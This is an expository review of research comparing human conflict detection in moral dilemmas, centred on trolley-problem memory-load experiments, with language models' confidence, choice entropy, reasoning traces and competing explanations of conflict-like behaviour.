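# Signs of Conflict Between Intuition and Reflection in Language Models Facing Moral Dilemmas

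## How conflict is detected in human moral judgment

A moral dilemma is a choice in which serious moral considerations support incompatible actions. People who face one tend to be less sure of their answer, and report more difficulty reaching it, than people who face an easy moral choice. Psychologists treat these signs as evidence of conflict detection, meaning that a person registers, not necessarily consciously, that the case supports competing answers. They call a measurable sign of conflict detection, such as lower confidence or a longer response time, a marker. In recent years researchers have put similar dilemmas to language models, and some of the results resemble the human markers, though how much the resemblance means depends on what the markers mean in people.

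The usual test case is a runaway trolley. In the version Białek and De Neys (2017) used in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, the trolley is heading for five people tied to the tracks. Respondents say whether they would pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it would kill one person. A rule against killing supports "no", and a count of the lives at stake supports "yes". Philosophers call reasons based on rules about acts deontological and reasons based on the total of good and bad consequences utilitarian. This is a sacrificial dilemma, in which harming one person would save several others.

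If the numbers in the trolley dilemma are swapped, one man lies on the main track and five people on the side track, so pulling the lever would kill five to save one. The rule against killing still supports "no", and now so does the count of lives. The original is a high-conflict dilemma and the swapped version a low-conflict one. The two differ in little besides the numbers, so a respondent who handles them differently must be reacting to the numbers.

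### Greene's account and the question it left open

The psychologist Joshua Greene proposed the best-known explanation of why the original trolley case feels hard. In his dual-process account, an automatic, emotional process produces the aversion to killing, while slower, effortful reasoning supports the choice with the better outcome. Patil and colleagues (2021) describe the result as a response conflict between two independent processes.

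Greene's evidence came partly from brain imaging, according to *Moral Dilemmas*, a survey of this research by Demaree-Cotton and Kahane. He and his colleagues compared hard cases with easy ones. In one hard case, a mother must smother her crying baby to keep soldiers from finding a group of hidden villagers. In one easy case, a mother considers killing her baby simply because she does not want it. The hard cases produced more activity in brain areas that neuroscientists link to conflict and cognitive control. In another experiment, an extra mental task slowed judgments in favour of the sacrifice but did not affect judgments against it.

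Other researchers dispute the pairing of rules with intuition and consequences with reflection. Kahane and colleagues found that people reach the utilitarian answer intuitively when the duty is trivial and the stakes are large, as when a lie would save a life. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study that also goes against the pairing. Thinking about the reasons for a choice made participants more sensitive to moral norms but not to consequences.

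A more important objection for interpreting markers of conflict is that they do not prove, on their own, that two kinds of thinking are competing. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane describe a hospital director with one liver and two dying boys. The same value, a child's life, supports both options, and presumably the same mental process registers both losses, but the director would still feel torn.

Greene's account also left open whether people who answer "no" to the original trolley case notice the five lives and decide against saving them, or whether the aversion to killing settles the matter before they consider the five. Białek and De Neys set out three possibilities. In a serial model, intuition comes first and deliberation is optional. People who answer "no" have stopped at intuition, so the five lives should not affect how sure they feel. In a parallel model, both processes start together.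 People who answer "no" have at least begun to count lives and should feel some conflict, as long as they have the mental capacity to deliberate. In a hybrid model, intuition itself supplies both the aversion to killing and the concern for the five lives, so the conflict should persist even when something hampers deliberation.

Białek and De Neys had already published evidence against the serial model in 2016. In that study, people who answered "no" were slower and less confident on high-conflict dilemmas than on the swapped versions, and experiments that tracked the path of a computer mouse towards the chosen answer gave consistent results. These results could not distinguish the parallel model from the hybrid one, so the two psychologists had to interfere with deliberation to do that.

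### The memory-load experiments

The 2017 paper reports three online studies with nearly the same procedure. Each participant answered four dilemmas, two in the high-conflict version and two with the numbers swapped. The dilemmas involved a trolley, a missile heading for an airliner, poisonous fumes in a hospital, and a tour guide stuck in the mouth of a flooding cave. In each, one group outnumbered the other five to one.

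Each dilemma came in two parts, the first of which described the danger. Participants then briefly saw a pattern of dots on a grid, which they had to remember while they read the rest of the dilemma, gave a verdict and rated it. Showing the pattern earlier would have made the dilemma hard to read, and showing it later would have let participants deliberate before they had anything to memorize. Half the participants got five scattered dots, a pattern that earlier research had found to burden the working memory that deliberation needs. The other half got four dots in a line, which takes up little working memory. At the end, participants picked their pattern out of four candidates. Białek and De Neys excluded those who remembered the dots badly, since they might have been ignoring the memory task.

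The key comparison was for people who answered "no" to a high-conflict dilemma. They also answered "no" to the swapped version, so only the conflict differed. People who answered "yes" to the original and "no" to the swapped version changed their verdict too, so any change in their confidence might reflect the difference between acting and holding back.

The table gives the main results. All ratings ran from 1 to 7, and each change is the rating on high-conflict dilemmas minus the rating on low-conflict ones.

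| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Would you do it? | Is it morally acceptable? | Is it morally acceptable? |
| Participants in the analysis | 191 | 141 | 151 |
| "Yes" to high-conflict version | 80% | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| "Yes" to low-conflict version | 11.6% | 12.6% | 15.3% |
| What participants rated | Confidence | Confidence | Difficulty and feeling conflicted, averaged |
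| Change among those answering "no" | −0.66 | −0.64 | +0.60 |
| Change among those answering "yes" | −0.33 | −0.60 | +0.64 |
| Detectable effect of the hard dot pattern on the change | None | None | None |

Study 2 asked what is acceptable, the more traditional question, rather than what participants would do, in case the personal wording had made the conflict unusually vivid. Participants in moral studies often hear that no answer is wrong, so their confidence ratings might mean something different than when an answer can be wrong. In Study 3, Białek and De Neys therefore asked how hard the decision had been and whether participants had felt conflicted. The two ratings were strongly correlated (0.83), and both rose by about a tenth on the high-conflict versions.

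Across all three studies, people who answered "no" scored 0.63 points, or about 12 percent, lower in confidence on high-conflict dilemmas, with the Study 3 ratings reversed to stand in for confidence. The hard dot pattern made no detectable difference to that drop. Failing to detect a difference is weak evidence that there is none, so Białek and De Neys also calculated a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another does. The data were at least 32 times more likely under a model with an effect of conflict alone than under one in which load changed that effect. Białek and De Neys concluded that intuition supplies both considerations at once. They allowed that deliberation might still be needed to settle the conflict in favour of the sacrifice, and that Greene may have had something like the hybrid model in mind all along.

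The drop in confidence is solid, because it appeared under two different questions and the difficulty ratings agreed with it. The inference from the memory load is weaker, because it works only if the dots hampered deliberation. In Study 1 the hard pattern made people less willing to sacrifice, as Greene's account predicts, but only in the airliner and cave dilemmas. In Studies 2 and 3 it had no such effect. Białek and De Neys reasonably reply that the same task disrupted reasoning about logic and probability in a good deal of earlier work, but nothing in Studies 2 and 3 confirms that it hampered deliberation there. The critical groups were also small, with about 50 people answering "no" in Study 1 and about 65 in each of the others.

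The response-time results were less clear. People who answered "no" did not show the slowing that Białek and De Neys found in 2016, possibly because response times in the new design included the time participants spent reading. The lack of slowing is therefore not enough to show that they detected no conflict.

It is also unclear what "no" means, because in the trolley pair obeying the rule and doing nothing are the same behaviour. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026), in *Norm conflicts and morality*, stress that standard sacrificial dilemmas cannot distinguish a deontological answer from a general preference for inaction. Someone who dislikes intervening, and who can see that five is more than one, would show the same dip in confidence. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people who answer "no" register the number of lives, but weaker evidence that this number competes with a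 moral rule.

Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer get around the problem by adding cases in which the norm requires intervening, for instance to reverse a harmful action that an assistant has already started. They also let participants skip dilemmas they feel unable to decide. Their statistical model treats detecting a conflict and resolving it as separate events. When norm and consequences disagree, the respondent detects the conflict with probability Con, then either resolves it with probability Res or skips the dilemma. If C and N measure how strongly the consequences and the norm influence the respondent, a respondent who resolves the conflict favors the consequences with probability C/(C + N) and the norm with probability N/(C + N). The chance of detecting a conflict and then skipping is Con × (1 − Res). Someone with a high Con and a high Res will notice nearly every conflict and rarely leave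 one undecided, so a definite verdict does not show that the respondent missed the conflict.

### Three meanings of "high-conflict"

Studies of language models borrow vocabulary from this research, including "high-conflict", which has at least three meanings there. In the strictest, illustrated by the trolley pair, the content of the dilemma defines the conflict, and a matched version without the conflict serves as the control.

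*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) defines conflict formally by its content. It used a language model to extract dilemmas from four classical works and write each duty as a logical constraint. A solver, a program that tests whether a set of constraints can all hold together, then confirmed for 156 of 185 candidates that a person could fulfil either duty but never both. This check rules out a compromise but does not establish that both duties are serious. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane give the example of someone who has promised to meet a friend for coffee and on the way sees a child collapse in the street. The person cannot both keep the promise and help the child, so the case would presumably pass the solver's test, though nobody would call it a dilemma.

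Other researchers define conflict by how people respond. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, compared patients who had damage to a brain region involved in social emotions with healthy people and with other patients. They used 21 scenarios about direct, personal harm and labelled eight of them low-conflict because the comparison groups were unanimous or nearly unanimous. They labelled the other 13 high-conflict, and healthy participants also took longer to respond to those.

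Kahane and Shackel (2008), in *Do abnormal responses show utilitarian bias?*, objected that the high-conflict and low-conflict labels reflected behaviour and had no consistent basis in the scenarios' content. They had five professional philosophers sort the scenarios. The philosophers classed only eight of the 13 high-conflict scenarios, along with two of the low-conflict ones, as pure choices between a utilitarian and a non-utilitarian option. Koenigs and colleagues re-analysed their data using this sorting, and their main finding held up. The patients gave the utilitarian answer 71 percent of the time, against 51 and 49 percent in the comparison groups. The labels are still unsuitable for studying markers of conflict, because if a scenario is labelled high-conflict for drawing slow and divided responses, people will respond to it slowly by definition.

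The remaining meaning of conflict depends on the judgment of whoever wrote the scenarios. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) presents a survey of 687 "low-ambiguity" scenarios, such as a driver who can wait for a pedestrian or accelerate into them, and 680 "high-ambiguity" ones, such as a terminally ill mother who asks her child to help her die. Paid annotators checked that the low-ambiguity cases had a clearly better option. The researchers used a language model to expand 100 handwritten examples into the high-ambiguity set, then checked it for duplicates and incoherent cases. Later work still uses these labels, including *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026). *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) adds another meaning, calling scenarios high-conflict when two classifiers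 applied to a model's internal activations disagree about them.

Findings about one meaning of conflict do not carry over to another, because each can hold without the others. People can split almost evenly on a question while each person's own answer stays fairly stable. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeatedly asked 82 people which of two patients should get a kidney. One pair of patients split the answers 53 to 47, yet the average participant picked the same patient 86 percent of the time. On uncontroversial pairs the figure was 99 percent or more, so people do waver more on questions that divide them, but far less than the near-even split would suggest. A person can also feel conflicted without being unsure. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane describe a soldier who must leave injured civilians to die because stopping would endanger the unit.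 The soldier may be certain that this is right and still find it agonising.

The labelled scenarios raise a different problem, since assisted suicide and a pedestrian crossing differ in much more than ambiguity. If a model is less certain about the assisted suicide case, the cause could be the topic, the wording, or how often such cases appear in its training text. A model's uncertainty also may not follow human disagreement. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) reports that models match human judgments where people largely agree but fail to reproduce the spread of opinion where people disagree.

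### What there is to measure in a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one. Given the trolley case and told to answer yes or no, a model might assign 0.8 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". Anyone with full access to the model can read these probabilities. *Where Paths Split* (2026), for example, has the model begin its answer with "From a" and compares the probability that the next token begins "utilitarianism" with the probability that it begins "deontology".

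Choice entropy condenses such a pair of probabilities into one number. With two options, one of which has probability p, it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

The result is 0 when the model always gives the same answer, 1 when it chooses each option equally often, and about 0.72 for the 80–20 split above.

The closest human marker to a token probability is a confidence rating, but the two are only loosely comparable. A rating is a person's assessment of a decision already made, whereas a token probability belongs to a word and can change with the phrasing of the question or the order of the options. Scherrer and colleagues therefore gave their models every scenario in six forms, using three phrasings with the two options in either order, and averaged the results. However, a model that always picks the first option will average exactly 50–50, the highest possible entropy, without weighing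 the options against each other. To catch such cases, they measured a model's consistency across the six forms separately from its uncertainty within each.

Many companies do not disclose token probabilities, so researchers use repeated sampling instead, asking the same question many times and counting the answers. Small samples give only rough estimates. Scherrer and colleagues drew ten answers per question form on their high-ambiguity scenarios. With ten answers, a model with a 5 percent chance of refusing to pull the lever would give identical answers about 60 percent of the time and would wrongly appear certain.

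The human counterpart to sampling a model repeatedly is asking the same person again on another day. Boerstler and colleagues cite earlier work by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, where 8 to 20 percent of participants changed their verdict on sacrificial dilemmas. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) followed 404 people through three to five sessions of choices about kidney allocation. Participants changed their answer to a repeated case 6 to 20 percent of the time, more often when the trade-off was harder. But people get tired, and some simplify how they decide as the sessions go by. Earlier sessions don't affect a model that starts each conversation afresh. Its answers to the same prompt vary because the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. How much they vary depends on temperature, a setting the experimenter chooses that sharpens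 or flattens those probabilities.

One can also ask the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 7, using the exact question that Białek and De Neys put to people. The model's ratings are less comparable to human ratings than the shared wording suggests, because they are also generated text, and nothing in the procedure ties them to the token probabilities behind the verdict. A model could report a 6 while its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" were nearly equal. Even with people, Białek and De Neys warn against reading much into the absolute rating and rely on the difference between matched versions. The same precaution makes sense for models.

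Reasoning models add another source of evidence because they are trained to write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before answering. The trace's length resembles response time, and its contents resemble what people report when asked to think aloud. A model that answers without a trace does about the same amount of computation before its first word whatever the dilemma, so it has no equivalent of human response time. Trace length does vary across dilemmas, but it also reflects how wordy training has made the model.

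Reasoning traces also complicate the other measures. Once a model has reasoned its way to pulling the lever, the probability of "Yes" may be close to 1, even if a second run of the same model would have reached the opposite conclusion. Detecting this uncertainty requires sampling many complete traces. Turning the trace off is only roughly equivalent to Białek and De Neys's dot-memorization task, because it removes the written steps but leaves the network's internal computation as it was. Where a company shows only a summary of the trace, the visible length and hesitations may be those of the summary.

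## Three explanations of conflict-like behaviour in models

Suppose a language model is less sure of its verdict on the original trolley case than on the swapped version, writes a longer reasoning trace for it, and calls the choice agonising. In a person, this would suggest a conflict between the rule against killing and the aim of saving more lives. The model may have the same conflict, but it may instead have detected only that the case is hard, or learned to write like someone who is torn.

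### Competing considerations

On this explanation, a model that reads the trolley case forms something like two signals, one for the rule against killing and one for the lives at stake, and both influence its verdict. In the original case the signals favour opposite answers, so small differences can change the verdict from one run to the next.

*Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* hypothesises that a moral dilemma resembles a better-studied clash, between what a model learned in training and what it is told in the prompt. Such clashes affect a model's output in predictable ways, and researchers use the spread of its probabilities as one sign of them. In a moral dilemma, both sides of the clash would come from training.

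In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) makes the stronger claim that models represent "moral tension itself, not a pre-resolved judgment". In one of the paper's dilemmas, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony, so care conflicts with authority. If a model settled such a case while reading it, one concern should dominate its internal representation. Reblitz-Richardson argues that both concerns contribute about equally and calls this "understanding before choice".

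The models in that paper were base models, which are trained to predict text but have not had post-training, the further training that turns a model into an assistant. So any tension they represent can't come from learning to sound thoughtful for users. But a model could represent a tension that doesn't affect its answers, and Reblitz-Richardson does not claim otherwise. The idea that the tension makes answers less predictable is still a conjecture in the probing paper.

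### A signal of difficulty

A model might instead learn that certain questions are hard, ambiguous or disputed without representing what makes them so. The trolley problem may be one such question, because writers often introduce it as a puzzle that divides people. A model could learn that reputation along with the wording. It would then reason for longer, qualify its judgment with words such as "perhaps" and spread its answers more evenly between the options, even if no rule against killing influenced its response.

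Models carry signals of difficulty and ambiguity. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) used probes to predict how difficult people had judged maths and coding problems to be. Probes are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's internal activations. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) describes a signal of question ambiguity concentrated in a few neurons. Neither paper is about moral dilemmas, but together they make it plausible that a model could represent a dilemma as "hard" or "unclear" without representing two opposed reasons.

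Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, states that the length of a model's reasoning tracks how difficult a judgment is, even when there is no correct answer. In that study, models and people chose which of two social media posts was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Davidson proposes that a decision-maker starts with the most important attribute, here the offensiveness of the language. If the posts differ on it, the decision is quick. If both contain the same slur, the decision-maker has to compare other attributes, such as the replies. This extra work breaks a tie and doesn't require moral considerations to conflict.

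That account fits the trolley pair less well than it first appears. The numbers are five to one in both versions, so a model that checked them first could stop there each time and would find the original no harder. The account can explain longer reasoning on the original only if the model looks beyond the numbers, which brings back the competing rule, or reacts to the case's reputation. Davidson allows for something like the second possibility, suggesting that models may have learned a general tendency to reason longer about ambiguous comparisons.

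Another explanation is based on familiarity. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod (2025) trained models on the steps of a maze-solving algorithm and argues that trace length depends less on a problem's complexity than on its distance from the training data. The original trolley case is among the most discussed thought experiments in philosophy, while the swapped version is a control that few people outside psychology have reason to write about. If unfamiliarity lengthens reasoning, a model should spend longer on the swapped version, the opposite of the human pattern.

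None of these papers claims that models facing a moral dilemma respond to its difficulty instead of to opposed considerations. The probing paper comes closest. It names difficulty as a possible confound for its own hypothesis, because difficult scenarios might separately cause both the disagreement between its probes and the variation in the model's answers.

### Learned language

The remaining explanation is that models learn to sound conflicted. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, propose that models engage in "moral ventriloquism", meaning that they have picked up the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning. In post-training, human raters or other AI systems reward answers that seem ethically appropriate, such as those that invoke human rights, universal principles and the minimization of harm. Models therefore learn to use such language whenever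 a moral dilemma comes up, whether or not it relates to their choice. Acknowledging both sides and expressing regret would presumably also be rewarded, so a model could learn to describe itself as torn even when its verdict never wavered.

Kasat and colleagues call this an interpretive hypothesis and say that establishing it would require evidence from inside the network. They also acknowledge a risk of circularity. They graded answers on a scale of moral development whose top stages resemble what post-training rewards, so models might score highly simply because the scale and the training favour the same language.

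Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, take a firmer view of reasoning traces in general. They argue that when a model writes "aha", the only difference at the next step is that the text it is continuing contains one more token, whereas when a person says "aha", something in their mind has just changed. The same argument would apply to "wait" or "on the other hand" in a trace about a trolley problem. Developers usually train reasoning models on whether the final answer is right, and apply little or no direct pressure to the steps before it. Even the readability of a trace can be a design choice. DeepSeek gave its R1 model additional training and filtering partly because an earlier version mixed English and Chinese in its traces.

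This is a good reason not to take such words at face value, but they may still sometimes accompany a real change. A model's next word depends on all the text before it, so several paragraphs about the one man on the side track could well alter the probability of "Yes". *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) takes an intermediate position. It calls reasoning performative when a model is already strongly confident of its final answer but keeps producing text that reads like deliberation. It argues that models do this on some questions but deliberate genuinely on others, and that backtracking is usually a sign of real uncertainty. The paper used multiple-choice questions with correct answers, so its position may not apply to dilemmas.

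*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) raises the possibility that a model explaining its verdict is rationalizing a choice already made. This is partly a matter of order in one common format, where the prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation. The words of the explanation then cannot have influenced the verdict, however anguished they are.

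Learned language easily explains why a model hedges, but not why its token probabilities would move towards 50–50. It also doesn't explain how the model reaches its verdict, so it could be true alongside either of the other explanations. The rule and the lives at stake might compete to determine the verdict, even if the model describes the dilemma in stock phrases it would have used anyway.

### What an even split can mean

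Even if the measurements don't rely on the model's descriptions of itself, they can be hard to interpret. If a model answers "Yes" to the original trolley case in half of its runs, the cause could be conflict, indifference, missing information or an unstable reading of the prompt.

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, give a formal account of how conflict differs from indifference in people. They assume that a person judges a choice by several priorities, such as saving as many people as possible and protecting family, each with its own weight. Instead of netting these against each other, they add up the evidence for one option (s⁺) and the evidence for the other (s⁻) separately. Two quantities follow:

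r = s⁺ + s⁻ and κ = s⁺ − s⁻.

r measures how much is at stake for the person, and κ measures how clearly one option wins. If r falls below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If r is high enough but κ is small relative to r, the person is in conflict. Flanigan and Si illustrate indifference with a trolley that will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich, and conflict with a choice between one's mother and 1,000 strangers.

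The table below applies this to the running example, with invented numbers. The concern for lives has strength 0.5, the rule against killing has strength 0.4, and s⁺ is the evidence for pulling the lever. The person is indifferent if r is under 0.2, and in conflict if the absolute value of κ is less than a quarter of r.

| Choice | s⁺ | s⁻ | r | κ | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trolley case | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Conflict |
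| Swapped version | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | Clear "no" |
| Plastic bag or old sandwich | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0 | Indifference |

Swapping the numbers changes κ but not r, because the same two considerations are present at the same strength. Standard statistical models for learning preferences from choices use a single difference like κ, so they treat the sandwich choice and the trolley problem as nearly the same kind of toss-up. Choice entropy has the same limitation, since it depends only on how often each answer appears.

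A small improvement to one option can help distinguish indifference from conflict. A coin on one of the tracks might sway someone indifferent between the bag and the sandwich, but one more stranger would hardly sway someone torn between their mother and 1,000 strangers.

People who are undecided also don't necessarily choose at random when forced to choose. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, asked 122 people which of two patients should receive a kidney, in 15 pairings. One group had to pick a patient, and the other could also opt to flip a coin, which it did 30 percent of the time. If people who wanted the coin had picked at random when forced, about 77 percent of the forced group's choices would have gone to the more popular patient, but 83 percent did. Forced choices can therefore look fairly settled even when there is a good deal of indecision, so an 80–20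 split from a model does not rule out conflict, just as a 50–50 split does not establish it.

Missing information may also explain divided answers. The trolley case doesn't say whether the man on the side track could hear a warning, or whether the lever has ever worked. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva drew their everyday dilemmas from an online forum where readers can respond that they need more information. A model restricted to "Yes" and "No" can't do this, so its answers may vary with the details it assumes. If so, supplying the missing facts should make the answers more uniform, whereas a model with a real conflict would stay divided unless the facts changed what was at stake.

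Finally, a model may read a question differently depending on its wording and have a firm answer to each reading. Suppose it answers "Yes" with probability 0.99 under half of the wordings and 0.01 under the other half. The average probability is 0.5, so choice entropy is 1 overall but only about 0.08 within any single wording, which is why Scherrer and colleagues measured overall and within-wording entropy separately. If entropy is high within each wording, instability across wordings cannot be the whole explanation, though conflict, indifference and missing information all remain possible.

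Models' verdicts can change substantially when a dilemma is presented differently. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva rewrote 2,939 dilemmas while keeping the underlying moral conflict the same, and put them to four models. Minor edits, such as changing an irrelevant detail, altered 7.5 percent of verdicts, about as many as the models' ordinary inconsistency would produce. Retelling the story from a different point of view altered 24.3 percent. Changing the format of the request, for instance by asking for the explanation before the verdict, had an even larger effect, with verdicts from differently structured prompts agreeing only 67.6 percent of the time. An experimenter who compares the original trolley case with the swapped version therefore needs to use the same wordings for both.

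### Where the predictions differ

The table below compares each explanation's predictions for the original trolley case and the swapped version. A reversal is a change from one verdict to its opposite before the final answer. The symbol ◆ marks predictions on which the explanations disagree.

| Marker | Competing considerations | Signal of difficulty | Learned language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, from token probabilities or repeated answers | Lower on the original | Lower on the original | ◆ The same on both |
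| Confidence, as the model rates itself | Lower on the original | Lower on the original | Lower on the original, or low on both if trolley wording is enough to trigger it |
| Reasoning length | Longer on the original | Longer on the original; ◆ longer on the swapped version if unfamiliarity drives length | Longer on the original, or long on both |
| Reversals | ◆ More on the original, when the text turns to the opposing consideration | ◆ More on the original, after any kind of rechecking | ◆ More phrases like "wait" on the original, but the measurable verdict stays put |
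| Hedging | More on the original | More on the original | More on the original, or frequent on both |
| Internal signals | ◆ Separate signals for the rule and the lives, opposed on the original and aligned on the swapped version; altering either one shifts the verdict | ◆ One signal, stronger on the original; altering it changes how certain the model is but favours neither answer | ◆ A verdict equally firm on both versions; altering the signals behind the wording leaves it alone |

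Hedging is the least informative marker, because all three explanations predict more of it on the original version. It would count against the learned-language explanation only if a model hedged on the original but not on the swapped version, and its measured probabilities also changed. Even then, the evidence would come from the change in probabilities.

Measured confidence can separate learned language from the other two explanations, but the trolley pair is too coarse to separate those two from each other, since swapping the numbers removes both the conflict and the dilemma's reputation for being hard. A graded series would separate them better. If the number of people on the main track rises from five to 50 and then to 5,000, the argument for pulling the lever gets stronger while the rule against killing stays the same, so a model that weighs the two should become steadily more certain.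 A model reacting to the dilemma's reputation has much less reason to change, because the scenario still resembles a trolley problem.

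## Confidence on high-conflict and low-conflict dilemmas

Of the three explanations, only learned language predicts that a model will be equally sure of its verdict on the original trolley case and on the swapped version. Most published measurements cannot test this prediction because they compare dilemmas that differ in much more than conflict. A small study that used matched versions found no consistent drop in the confidence that models reported.

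### Uncertainty about the case and sensitivity to the prompt

A model's answers can split evenly because it is undecided or because its firm answer changes with the wording, and a calculation can tell the two apart. Suppose two models answer the trolley case under two wordings. The unstable model says "yes" with probability 0.95 under one wording and 0.05 under the other. The undecided model says "yes" with probability 0.5 under both. Each averages 0.5, so the entropy of the average is 1 bit for both models. Within a single wording, though, the unstable model's entropy is only

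H(0.95) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits,

while the undecided model's is still 1 bit. The entropy of the average always splits into two parts:

H(average p) = average H(p) + D.

D, which information theorists call mutual information, measures how much the answer depends on which prompt the model receives.

| | "Yes" under wording 1 | "Yes" under wording 2 | Entropy of the average | Average entropy within a wording | D |
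|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable model | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Undecided model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the undecided model is uncertain about the case itself.

A high D is a defect if the prompts are rewordings of one dilemma. If they are different dilemmas, a model that gives firm but different answers to them will have a high D, which is not a defect.

### Ambiguous and clear-cut scenarios

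In 2023, Scherrer and colleagues tested 28 models from seven companies on their high-ambiguity and low-ambiguity scenarios. These models are now several generations old, but the survey is still the broadest comparison of its kind. Most models strongly favoured the commonsense action on low-ambiguity scenarios and were uncertain on high-ambiguity ones, which at this coarse level resembles how people respond.

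The exceptions on the low-ambiguity scenarios were six of the smallest models. OpenAI's three gave firm answers that changed with the phrasing of the question and the order of the options, like the unstable model above. The models from Google and the research project BigScience gave much the same answers across question forms but were unsure each time, like the undecided model. Neither pattern has much to do with moral conflict, since low-ambiguity scenarios, such as one where a driver can wait for a pedestrian, are not dilemmas.

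On the high-ambiguity scenarios, seven models kept a clear preference, including GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Google's text-bison-001. Their average entropy across scenarios was about 0.7 bits, equivalent to an 80–20 split, so even these models were somewhat uncertain. The four named models also agreed closely with one another. For example, all four strongly preferred refusing to help the terminally ill mother die.

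Scherrer and colleagues suspect that post-training on human preferences gave these models opinions that carried over to ambiguous cases. Most of the open models had learned only to follow instructions on academic tasks, and they stayed uncertain. The comparison is only suggestive, because the confident models were also large for their families. One of the seven confident models, Google's flan-t5-xl, was an open model without preference training, so such training can't fully explain the confidence.

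The scoring may also have inflated some entropies. The researchers discarded refusals and other invalid answers, and if a model gave no valid answer to a question form, they entered a probability of 0.5. A model that always refused would have looked perfectly undecided. The effect is probably small, because telling models not to refuse was enough to get answers.

Two later papers give reason to doubt that clear-cut scenarios provide a fixed baseline. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* reuses the scenarios with four newer models, including GPT-4.1, and reads their token probabilities directly. It places a short, irrelevant story, such as one about a foul smell, before each scenario. Unpleasant stories made the models less likely to choose the action that follows the moral rule. For Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, the probability fell by more than 30 percent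 on average, even on low-ambiguity scenarios. If a model's probability of waiting for the pedestrian fell from 0.95 to 0.65, its entropy would rise from 0.29 to 0.93 bits, even though no moral consideration had changed. Letting a model reason first reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports an experiment that added morally relevant context (consequences, emotions or personal relationships) to scenarios about rules such as "do not kill". Most models shifted towards breaking the rule. For killing, the average shift was 0.101 with consequences added and 0.047 with emotions added. For cheating, adding consequences made almost no difference (0.004).

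These results suggest that considerations opposed to a rule influence models' choices, as the competing-considerations explanation requires. But a shift towards breaking a rule can make a model either less or more certain. If its probability of following the rule falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the model has become less certain, but if the probability falls from 0.45 to 0.35, the model has become slightly more certain about breaking the rule.

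A model can show almost no measurable uncertainty on the trolley case, the textbook high-conflict dilemma. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) asked GPT-4o whether the sacrifice was morally permissible, and 99 percent of its answers were utilitarian. Two randomly chosen answers would differ only about 2 percent of the time, whereas 8 to 20 percent of people change their verdict when they face a sacrificial dilemma again. An earlier study had found GPT-4o much less utilitarian. Himmelreich traced that result to the question "Should I…?", which had triggered refusals. Counting those refusals as answers against the sacrifice would have made the model look divided when its answers were nearly unanimous.

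### Models differ more than dilemmas do

If conflict lowers confidence, a model should be more confident about some kinds of dilemma than others. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, looked for such differences in 32 open models. They used scenarios modelled on the Moral Machine, a large experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Each of the nine sets of 1,000 scenarios varied one feature of the choice, such as how many people would die, how old they were, or whether the car had to swerve.

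The researchers made each model begin its answer with the word "Case", then read the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token. They defined confidence as (2p − 1)², where p is the probability of the more likely option. This is 0 for an even split, 0.36 for 80–20 and 0.81 for 95–5.

Confidence depended more on the model than on the feature. Most models in Google's Gemma family were confident whatever the scenario was about, while Meta's Llama models tended to be unsure throughout. People strongly prefer to save the larger group but are divided over whether the car should swerve, yet most models were about equally confident on both questions.

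This seems to count against any explanation on which models register how hard a dilemma is, but the comparison has two weaknesses. People can disagree about swerving without each of them finding the question hard. The scenarios about numbers also seem to mix high-conflict and low-conflict cases. In a published example, the car will kill one woman if it stays on course and three people if it swerves, so staying on course both saves more people and avoids intervening, as in the swapped trolley case. In other scenarios, the car presumably has to swerve into the smaller group, as in the original trolley case. Kwon and colleagues do not report confidence for the two kinds separately. Doing so would come close to the matched test that Białek and De Neys gave people.

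They also split each model's entropy into the two parts described above, but with different scenarios as the prompts. Total entropy is then a poor measure of hesitation. For example, a model that always saves the larger group answers "1" in half the scenarios if that group appears as Case 1 half the time. Its total entropy is 1 bit, all of it D, although it never hesitates. The average entropy within a scenario is the part that reflects confidence.

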